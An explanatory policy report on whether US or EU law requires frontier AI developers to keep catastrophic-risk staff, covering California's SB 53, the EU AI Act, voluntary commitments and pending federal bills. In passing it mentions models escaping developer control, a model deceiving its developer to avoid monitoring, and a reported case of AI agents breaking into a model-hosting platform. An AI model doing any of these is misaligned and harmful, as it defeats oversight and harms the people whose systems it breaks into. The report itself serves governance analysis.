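# Does any US or EU law require frontier AI developers to keep catastrophic-risk staff?

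## What would it mean for a law to require catastrophic-risk staff?

As of December 2026, no law in the US or EU requires developers of the most capable AI models to employ people whose main job is to guard against catastrophe. The closest laws require developers to do certain safety work, or to describe how they organise it, but let them choose who does it.

The answer depends on what counts as requiring staff. A law can require a company to test its model for dangerous capabilities without requiring it to keep staff for that purpose. A company may also promise to have a safety team when no law requires one.

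### Which companies count as frontier developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. A single such model can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) identifies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta as the five leading companies in capability.

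Capability is hard to define in a statute, so California's legislature used computing power as a stand-in in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a run of that size, even if it never releases the model.

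SB 53 then adds a revenue test, under which a frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. A small laboratory can therefore qualify because it belongs to a rich corporate group. A start-up that trains an enormous model on investors' money but has little revenue is exempt from the heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework. The legislature's findings acknowledge that smaller developers, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and call for more legislation.

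The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions that contain these thresholds. It took public comments on the definitions until June 2026.

The EU AI Act instead places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on providers of models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm that the most capable models may cause. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) cites a comparison by Gomez and colleagues, who found no direct EU counterpart to California's term "catastrophic risk".

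### What catastrophic-risk staff do

California defines catastrophic risk more narrowly than the everyday phrase suggests. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in the company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risk from information that is already public in much the same form.

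Catastrophic-risk staff, then, are employees whose main job is to assess, reduce or oversee risks of this sort from their employer's own models.

OpenAI's job advertisements give a fair picture of the work. *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* divides the Preparedness team's work into forecasting what models will be able to do, keeping safeguards ahead of those abilities, and setting targets that other teams help to meet. The process starts with a threat model, a detailed account of how a disaster could happen. For a biological attack, the account covers who would attempt it, which steps they would fail at without help, and whether an AI model could get them through those steps. *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* advertises a job writing these accounts for biology, cyberattacks and loss of control, and checking that the company's tests cover the dangerous steps. Colleagues then run the tests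 on the model. If it does well on a dangerous task, others build safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests, and "red-team" them, which means attacking them to find weaknesses. The threat modeller then estimates how much risk remains.

Other parts of the job are less like research. Staff have to protect the model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them has the model without its owner's safeguards. They also have to respond to incidents, which includes deciding whether a strange event in the logs is a fault or a model deceiving its developer to avoid monitoring. Finally, they have to advise on release. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but Stelling and colleagues point out that the company's leadership can also decide without it.

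Large technology companies have long employed people with "safety", "trust" or "security" in their titles, but most of them don't work on catastrophic risk. Content moderators deal with individual posts or outputs that break the rules, usually after the fact. Privacy staff protect personal data. Ordinary security staff keep intruders out of the company's networks and customer accounts. A company could do all of this very well and still have nobody who has asked whether its next model could help someone make a pathogen. Security work overlaps most with catastrophic-risk work, because the engineer who guards the payroll system may also guard the model weights. Under the definition used here, that engineer counts only if their main job is protecting the weights or addressing some other catastrophic risk.

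A California whistleblower law already contains a similar definition. Section 1107 of the state's Labor Code, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, defines a "covered employee" as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This is broader than catastrophic-risk staff in one respect, because the responsibility need not be the person's main job. The section defines whom the whistleblower rules protect, but it does not require a company to have any such employees.

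Defining the staff by their work rather than by their team's name avoids confusion over whether a particular team still exists. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI denies this, but both sides agree that senior staff in separate subject areas now hold the team's responsibilities.

### What counts as law

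A rule about staff can appear in several kinds of document, and they differ in who has to obey them.

A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and everyone within its scope has to follow it. SB 53 is a statute. The EU AI Act is formally a "regulation", which in EU usage means legislation that applies directly in every member state, so it is comparable to a statute.

In the United States, by contrast, a regulation is a rule that a government agency writes under a power that a statute gives it. It binds companies as firmly as a statute does, provided the agency stays within that power. Earlier drafts of SB 53, for example, would have let California's Attorney General change the definitions of frontier model and large frontier developer by regulation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* recounts that the final version instead has the Department of Technology recommend changes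 and the Legislature adopt them. Only legislators can therefore change the 10^26 and $500 million figures.

An executive order is an instruction from a president or governor to the officials below them. It can redirect agencies and government spending, but it does not create duties for private companies unless a statute gives it that force. It generally cannot override state law either. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that doing so would take an act of Congress, despite a December 2025 executive order on state AI laws.

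A code of practice ranks lower still, though the EU's is backed by a statute. According to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the EU's Code is not legally binding, but a provider can follow it to show that it complies with the AI Act. A company may show compliance in another way, as the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but it must still comply with the Act. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026.

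Contracts bind the parties who sign them, and as a rule only those parties can sue. A government that buys AI services could include a staffing requirement in the contract. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer.

The least binding kind of commitment is a voluntary public one, which no statute obliges the company to make. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, places the White House Accord on Super Intelligence among the voluntary safeguards that the current administration favours. Developers' published safety frameworks, which explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, also began as voluntary commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* counted at least twelve companies that had published or announced one, and noted that many of the measures in them are voluntary.

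However, a promise to keep a safety team may become a legal duty under SB 53 if a large frontier developer writes it into its published framework. The law requires the developer to comply with that framework and sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It is not yet known how specific the wording has to be, and Stelling and colleagues call it legally unclear what would count as a violation.

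### Five grades of staffing duty

A document's rank determines whether a company has to obey it, but not how much the company has to do about staffing. The table below lists five grades of staffing duty, from strongest to weakest, each illustrated with a clause invented for this report.

| Grade | Kind of duty | Invented clause | Whom the company must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimum number of qualified people | "A developer shall employ at least twenty full-time staff qualified to assess catastrophic risk." | Twenty specialists |
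| 2 | Designated officer | "A developer shall appoint a chief catastrophic-risk officer and give the regulator that person's name." | One named person |
| 3 | Independent function with adequate resources | "A developer shall maintain a catastrophic-risk function, independent of its product teams, with adequate staff and budget." | A group of arguable size |
| 4 | Assigned and described responsibilities | "A developer shall assign responsibility for catastrophic risk and publish a description of how it has done so." | Whoever the company chooses |
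| 5 | Tasks only | "A developer shall test each new frontier model for catastrophic risk before release." | Nobody in particular |

The grades are ordered by how much each clause leaves to the company's judgment about staffing, not by how much safety it would provide. A lone officer with no budget satisfies grade 2 but may achieve less than a well-funded group under grade 3. However, an inspector can easily check whether the officer exists, while lawyers can dispute what "adequate" means.

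Even if a law set a minimum number of qualified staff, people could dispute who counts as "qualified". OpenAI's advertisement for a mitigations researcher asks for at least two years in AI safety, four years of research engineering and a degree in computer science or a related field, but those are one employer's preferences. The job pays $295,000 to $445,000 a year plus equity, so twenty such people would cost roughly $6 million to $9 million in salary. That is less than 2 per cent of the revenue at which a developer counts as large, and finding enough qualified people could be a bigger obstacle than paying them.

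In grade 3, independence means that the people who judge the risk do not report to the people who want to ship the product. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues for one version of this, an internal audit team that examines the company's risk management and reports to the board. He concedes that senior management can capture such a team, and that its value depends on whether its members can recognise bad practices. Stelling and colleagues found no established central risk function at any of the twelve companies whose frameworks they assessed. Only Anthropic described in any detail a post that would satisfy grade 2, its Responsible Scaling Officer.

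A company can meet grade 4 or grade 5 without a full-time specialist, but grade 4 requires it to say who is responsible. Under grade 5, the law specifies only an output. For example, the EU duties that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists for providers of systemic-risk models include tracking and reporting serious incidents and keeping the models secure. Both tasks need people, but neither duty, as listed, specifies which people or how many.

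Suppose a large developer breaks up its thirty-person catastrophic-risk team. Ten people leave, and the rest move into product groups, where they spend a few hours a week on risk work. A consultancy now tests new models for help with biological weapons, a script written by the old team runs the cyber tests, and a company lawyer summarizes the results for the regulator. The company has broken the grade 1 clause, since nobody does the work full time any more. It has very probably broken the grade 3 clause too, because the people who build the products now help to judge them. It still complies with the grade 2 clause as long as it keeps one officer, even if that officer has no staff. It has to update a web page to comply with the grade 4 clause, and it complies with the grade 5 clause as long as the tests take place.

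The consultancy in that story is plausible. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) assumes that skilled people are the bottleneck in AI safety work, and uses résumé counts and a multi-day work trial to test whether IT consulting firms could supply engineers and researchers for technical AI assurance.

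A grade 5 duty can still be a good law. A company could satisfy a headcount rule by employing twenty specialists whom management ignores, while a serious duty to test, with a regulator who reads the results, might stop a dangerous release. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind SB 53 roughly as follows: the companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk practices and gives public bodies the means to check them. The checking is the weak point. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) finds that SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act leave developers significant discretion over what their reports on internal use contain. A regulator who reads a report with little detail may not be able to tell whether a team, a contractor or a script did the work behind it.

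## What have developers promised about safety staff, and have they kept to it?

Since July 2023, leading AI developers have made three joint sets of voluntary commitments, each going a little further than the last on who does the safety work. None specifies a number of safety staff or a budget. The best-known promise with a figure came from OpenAI alone, which in 2023 pledged a fifth of its computing power at the time to one safety team. According to press reports, the team never received it.

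### The White House commitments of July 2023

The first seven companies to make commitments under President Biden were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). Fifteen companies had joined by the end of 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

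The commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) are mostly about tasks. The companies promised to red-team major new models for risks such as help with biological and chemical weapons, cyber capabilities and the ability to copy themselves, and to publish reports on their safety tests. These are grade 5 duties on the five-grade scale because a company could meet them with its own specialists or with outside contractors.

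Two of the eight commitments come closer to staffing. Under the third, companies limit access to unreleased model weights to people whose jobs require it, and set up an insider-threat programme to detect employees who might steal or leak the weights. The programme would need staff, but the companies did not say who would run it. Under the seventh, they "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams".

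That last phrase is the document's only mention of a safety team. It appears in the same sentence as advancing privacy and protecting children, under a heading about research on bias, discrimination and other societal risks. Most "trust and safety" staff, such as content moderators, do not work on catastrophic risk. The word "generally" also makes it hard to say what would count as a breach, since a company that halved such a team could still claim to have empowered the remaining staff. The commitment therefore adds nothing to grade 5.

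It is also unclear whether these promises are still in force. The companies intended them to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" took effect. No US or EU law requires a safety team, so on a natural reading the seventh commitment still applies. A company might argue that state laws now cover enough of the commitments to end all of them.

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

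On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists all five leading developers as signatories, with xAI joining the four that had signed in 2023.

In Clause VI of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which AGORA reproduces in an unofficial copy, the companies promise to keep their other commitments by, among other things, "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to do so". In Clause VII, they promise to be publicly transparent about how they do this. Together, the two clauses make a grade 4 duty because each company has to assign the work and describe how it has done so.

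The commitment to "sufficient resources" falls short of grade 3 because the clause does not require the safety staff to be independent of the product teams. "Sufficient" means enough to carry out clauses I to V, under which each company assesses its models, sets its own risk thresholds and plans what to do if a model crosses them. A company that sets itself an undemanding programme therefore needs few people to carry it out.

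The companies left themselves two more loopholes. First, they need not publish details that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". A company could argue that the size of its safety team is commercially sensitive, although it should still share it with trusted bodies such as its home government. Second, the opening paragraph allows the companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", which include Clause VI, to evolve as long as they publish their reasons. A company that cut its safety resources and explained why could therefore claim to have kept its commitments.

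Some of the signatories missed the deadline for their main promise, which was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, counts 20 signatories, including four companies that joined the original 16, and 12 companies with published policies. At least eight signatories therefore had not published a framework when METR made its count. The five leading developers had all published one by then.

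The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul text in the UK government's announcement, but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

The third set of commitments, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, came from the Trump administration on 29 September 2026. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* lists the company signatories: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Sundar Pichai (Google), Elon Musk (xAI), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) and Jensen Huang (the chip maker Nvidia).

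The signatories committed their companies to four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that hack into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
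4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the operating teams and the auditors.

The second layer, which is new, requires the companies to "empower an internal team to ensure all of the controls, monitoring, and detection" work as intended. Of the three joint commitments, this is the first that a developer with no internal safety team would plainly breach. The team also resembles the internal audit function that Schuett proposed, since it checks controls that other people operate and reports directly to the board committee.

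That puts the Accord just inside grade 3. It is weakest on resources, because "empower" is its only word about the team's money, staff or authority. Two people, perhaps part-time, with access to the test results and a slot at the board committee's meetings might be enough to comply. The board committee adds oversight but no specialists, since directors are not employees hired to assess risk.

The companies also decide for themselves what the controls must achieve. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, has criticized this. MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) quotes her, via the BBC, as saying that the companies get to "define what counts as safety". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document has no technical standards for the auditors, no penalties and no supervising agency.

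The case for the Accord is that outsiders are badly placed to write detailed rules. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump told reporters frontier models are complex and very hard for someone from outside to get into. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that letting companies choose their own auditors avoids the usual problems of government licensing, and that public promises may give the Federal Trade Commission grounds to act if a company breaks them. Both arguments make the internal team more important. If outsiders can't easily inspect a model, the company's own staff are the first people who could notice that something is wrong with it, and an outside auditor will depend heavily on what those staff have recorded.

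On 3 December 2026 US officials met the signatories to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes a White House statement that gives the companies until 31 December 2026 to "form an internal team" and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of their models. The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, they will coordinate the work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

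The change of verb from "empower" to "form" is slightly odd, because several of these companies have had safety teams for years. The officials may have had in mind a new kind of team that audits the controls. If not, a company could meet the deadline just by relabeling an existing group. As of December 2026, it is too early to say whether the companies have kept this promise.

### What the companies' own policies add

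The joint commitments are short because the detail is supposed to be in each company's own safety policy. METR dates the first of these policies to September 2023. The provisions about staff varied a good deal in the versions that the five leading developers published in 2024 and 2025.

Anthropic went furthest. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 committed it to keeping the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for making sure the company designed and carried out the policy properly. The board had to approve any changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who can elect some of the directors. This is a grade 2 promise with an unusually formal procedure for changing it.

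Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the chief executive or someone he designates, and a board committee oversees the process. Changes to the framework go through the same process. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The other three developers were vaguer. Google DeepMind named internal councils that could review its response when a model neared a dangerous level of capability. Meta described reviews by people from several disciplines, with senior leaders making the decisions. xAI wrote that it intended to assign "risk owners" to particular dangers, such as loss of control of a model. All of this is grade 4, because each company chooses who is responsible and reports the choice itself. None of the five set a headcount or a budget in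 its policy.

A company with a formal procedure for changing its policy can still make large changes to it. In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's reasoning is understandable, because a developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But a company could use the same argument to abandon a promise about staff. If a rival cut its safety team and moved faster as a result, the company could say that keeping its own team at full strength had become pointless.

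The change also seems to conflict with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic and the other companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. However, the clause that lets companies' approaches evolve may permit the change. California requires developers to follow their published frameworks, which makes breaking a promise riskier for a company, but only while the promise remains in the framework.

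### What happened to the teams

OpenAI has the longest record of forming and closing safety teams. It announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, the same month as the first White House commitments. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. Its goal was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI pledged to give the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years.

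Computing power ("compute") matters to a safety team about as much as staff do, because researchers cannot run experiments on large models without it. OpenAI's pledge was far more specific than anything in the joint commitments, but it was smaller than it sounds because it covered only a share of the compute the company had in July 2023. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute then and 1,000 units three years later. Giving the team 20 units would satisfy the pledge on both dates, but the team's share of the total would fall from 20 per cent to 2 per cent.

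The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. The company told Bloomberg that it was integrating the work more deeply across its research to meet its safety goals, but Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had come second to products. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had never supplied the 20 per cent. OpenAI also signed the Seoul promise of "sufficient resources" that May.

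OpenAI did not publish how it divided its compute, so nobody outside the company can settle who was right. But the team's leader and the reporters' sources agreed that the team was short of compute, and OpenAI's explanation was about where in the company the researchers would work, which does not address that complaint.

OpenAI later closed two smaller teams. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who advised the company on how ready it and the world were for highly capable AI, announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI was moving his AGI Readiness team into other groups. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) In February 2026 the newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which was formed in September 2024 and had six or seven people. OpenAI described this as routine reorganisation.

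Some of these cases are more relevant than others. Superalignment did catastrophic-risk research, while AGI Readiness mostly did policy research and advice. Mission Alignment's job was largely to explain the company's mission to employees and the public, so its closure probably removed few or no catastrophic-risk staff by the definition used here. The disputed case of the Preparedness team in July 2026 matters more than AGI Readiness or Mission Alignment, because that team tested new models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had advertised for a new head of Preparedness as recently as December 2025.

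Moving safety staff into other teams may not make a company less safe. A researcher who sits with the engineers can object to a design while it is still easy to change, whereas a separate team may first hear of it a week before release. But the researcher then has no budget of their own and reports to a manager whose success depends on shipping the product. Outsiders also find it harder to notice when safety work shrinks, because there is no longer a team whose closure would make the news.

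Musk has gone further and argued against having separate safety departments. In early 2026, after press reports that xAI had very few safety staff, he replied on X that safety is everyone's job. That approach is a poor fit for catastrophic risk, though many engineers would agree with him about ordinary product faults. Somebody has to spend months on a single question, such as whether a model could help a novice grow a virus, and people with other deadlines won't have the time. In September 2026 Musk signed the Accord, which includes a promise to empower an internal team.

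Some developers have added staff. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team reported in August 2024 that it had grown by 39 per cent in 2023 and by a further 37 per cent so far in 2024. In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. That is a large number for this field, but most of them may not work on catastrophic risk, and nobody can say how many do without a breakdown.

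Even a well-staffed safety team may have little effect if managers do not listen to it. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored concerns its staff had raised about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face hack. In that hack, the company's AI agents broke into a platform that hosts AI models. Executives had called for faster testing, according to company emails seen by the newspaper. If the report is right, OpenAI already employed the kind of staff that a staffing rule would require.

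### Why nobody can compare the headcounts

No leading developer regularly publishes the number of people who work on catastrophic risk. The available figures measure different things. Google DeepMind gave growth rates, which don't show staff size without a starting number, and Anthropic gave a count of transfers across three kinds of work. Job advertisements show that a company wants to hire, but not how many people it already has or how many have recently left.

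Even if every company published its number of safety staff, the totals would be hard to compare. One company might count everyone who has ever red-teamed a model, while another might count only full-time researchers. A company that pays outside firms to do its testing would look understaffed next to one that does the same work in-house. A useful disclosure would include full-time equivalents by type of work on a fixed date, with contractors listed separately, and the team's share of compute.

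*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025), which examines the Seoul commitments, lists facts about a frontier training run that a developer could share. These include which internal groups and outside bodies the company has assigned to evaluate the model, what resources and support they have, and how many weeks or months they get. Disclosing the time allowed would be useful because a team of fifty with four days to test a model may learn less than a team of ten with two months.

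The Accord may produce some of this information, since an outside auditor could hardly judge the second layer without asking who is on the internal team and what they do. But the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and none of the milestones CNA reports from the December meeting involves publishing team sizes.

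## Does US federal law require it?

As of December 2026, no federal statute, regulation or executive order requires a frontier developer to employ catastrophic-risk staff. The federal government came closest in 2023, when President Biden ordered developers to report on their most powerful models. That duty did not extend to staffing, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Several bills are pending in Congress, but the most detailed one would let each company decide who does its safety work.

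### Where a federal duty could be

The only way to confirm that no federal law requires catastrophic-risk staff is to look in each place where such a requirement could be and see what is there instead.

Congress has passed very few laws about AI itself. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 coordinates federal research, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires online platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones. Neither law covers catastrophic risk. In November 2026, Tam noted that the bipartisan proposals for mandatory safeguards had not yet become law.

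Because there is no federal frontier AI statute, an agency that wants to regulate developers has to rely on an older law written for another purpose. The Commerce Department tried to do this in 2024 but did not finish.

Federal contracts contain the nearest thing to a staffing duty. Contractors that handle classified information must appoint a facility security officer and a senior official to run their insider-threat programme. An AI developer with that kind of clearance therefore has a grade 2 duty, but those officers protect government secrets, so they are not catastrophic-risk staff. The White House budget office's April 2025 guidance on buying AI covers matters such as data rights, privacy and dependence on a single supplier, and does not require suppliers to employ safety staff. An individual agency may still have put a staffing clause in a contract, and outsiders can't rule that out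 because many contracts are not public.

The remaining possible sources of a federal requirement are voluntary testing agreements between companies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in August 2024. These gave the institute access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research. CAISI has no statute of its own, though a June 2026 draft bill would have given it one, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

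### The reporting duty of 2023

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. To bind private companies, he relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct parts of industry for national defence. The Act also lets the government demand information from companies to study the country's industrial base.

The order used that power to make the Commerce Department require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a general model that could seriously threaten national security or public health. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure California later used. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

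Companies had to report:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training process from attack
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them
- how the models performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were.

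None of these questions were about staff, so a company could have answered them all truthfully without having anyone whose main job was catastrophic risk. The order required companies to report the results of any red-team tests they had run, but it did not clearly require them to run any. Biden's order did require each major federal agency to designate a chief AI officer, and the Trump administration has kept that post. The federal government therefore has a grade 2 rule about AI for its own agencies but none for the companies that build the models.

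In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reporting quarterly. Developers would have had to report any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to start within six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer questions on much the same subjects as before. The rule never took effect because Commerce had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

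The Defense Production Act would have been a weak basis for a staffing duty in any case, because a power to collect information for industrial studies does not obviously include the power to tell a company whom to hire.

### Federal policy since the revocation

The current administration prefers voluntary testing of AI models. Roll Call reported in early June 2026 that Trump had just signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The reviews focus on cybersecurity. The White House Accord of September 2026 mentions an internal team, but the accord is also voluntary.

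Trump has been more forceful with the states. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress, in a legislative framework, for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

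Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that the president has no authority to cancel state laws. EPIC has made the same objection to the Federal Trade Commission, which in July 2026 proposed a policy statement treating laws like Colorado's AI Act as invalid where they conflict with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute.

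States may yield to federal pressure without a court ruling. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a state House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. Neither case proves that federal pressure was decisive, but both might discourage state legislators from proposing a staffing rule.

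### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four other sponsors, two from each party, and records no progress beyond the bill's referral to two House committees that day.

The bill borrows California's 10^26 threshold and most of its definition of catastrophic risk, but it has a different financial test. A developer would count as large if, over the previous three years, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. That would cover many of the heavily funded start-ups that California's $500 million revenue test misses, though not those with no revenue. "Very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in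 AI spending, would have further duties.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework would have to explain how the company implements "internal governance practices" to ensure that it follows the framework. This is a grade 4 duty. An outside auditor would also report each year on the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for the framework. That is stronger than an ordinary grade 4 duty, because someone independent would check whether the responsible people have any power. But the bill would not require the company to appoint these people. A company that had not appointed them could expect a bad audit report, with a redacted copy on its own website, but the bill sets no specific penalty for failing to appoint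 them.

The company would have to name only three employees to the government, as points of contact. It could not develop or operate a frontier model without filing their details, and would face a penalty of $10,000 a day if it did. The main contact's job would be to receive inquiries, so the company could appoint a lawyer.

The bill is much stricter about the auditors' staff. The annual auditor would need experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Very large developers would also have to retain an "independent verification organization", a licensed body that reports at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards are adequate. To get a licence, the organization would have to submit its assessors' technical qualifications, so the Commerce Department would vet the assessors but not the developer's own safety staff. The inspectors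 would probably have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists as the developers.

If this bill passed, rules made under it could still create a staffing duty. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and those requirements would have to address internal governance. An ambitious Under Secretary might require every framework to name a responsible officer or guarantee a safety team's budget. Developers could object that Congress had authorised rules about documents, not hiring, and cite Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which calls the rulemaking power "narrow".

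A verification organization could also recommend that a company enlarge its safety team. The company would have 14 days to say how it would respond, and the organization would then give an opinion on the reply. The bill itself does not require the company to follow the recommendation, though the Under Secretary's rules could specify when corrective action is mandatory.

The bill may change substantially before a vote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build new models with little human involvement), but none of the reported changes concerns staff.

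### Other bills in Congress

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill is with the House Homeland Security Committee. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and report incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, and companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. These are grade 5 duties. A company would need someone who could switch the system off, but that person could spend most of their time on other work.

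The main proposal for evaluation before release is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill is also grade 5. Much of the testing expertise would be in the government rather than the company.

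Lieu and Obernolte's American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516), from April 2026, combines more than 20 earlier proposals, including support for AI whistleblowers. Like California's whistleblower law, this support would help existing safety staff but wouldn't require companies to hire any. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

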